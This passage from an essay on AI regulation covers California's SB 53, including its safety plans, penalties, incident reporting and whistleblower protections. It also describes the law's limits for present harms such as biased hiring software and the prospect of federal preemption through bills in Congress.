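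The largest developers must publish a plan for managing these risks and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who raise concerns, but does not require a licence or an outside audit. Much of this resembles the register that Toner and Tim Fist proposed in 2023, although California makes more of the information public and does not require companies to register each model.

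SB 53 does little for someone who loses a job because of biased software, since its incident reports concern severe physical dangers. California addresses some present harms through other laws, including one that requires large generative AI providers to add digital watermarks to their output. The state could address both kinds of harm without a single rule about demonstrable harm to decide which deserved attention.

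Congress could still override California's law. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), by a policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for state and federal safety laws, describes the negotiations over federal preemption and two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Risk Evaluation Act. If Congress overrode SB 53 without requiring similar reports from developers, the federal government would again depend on what companies chose to disclose.
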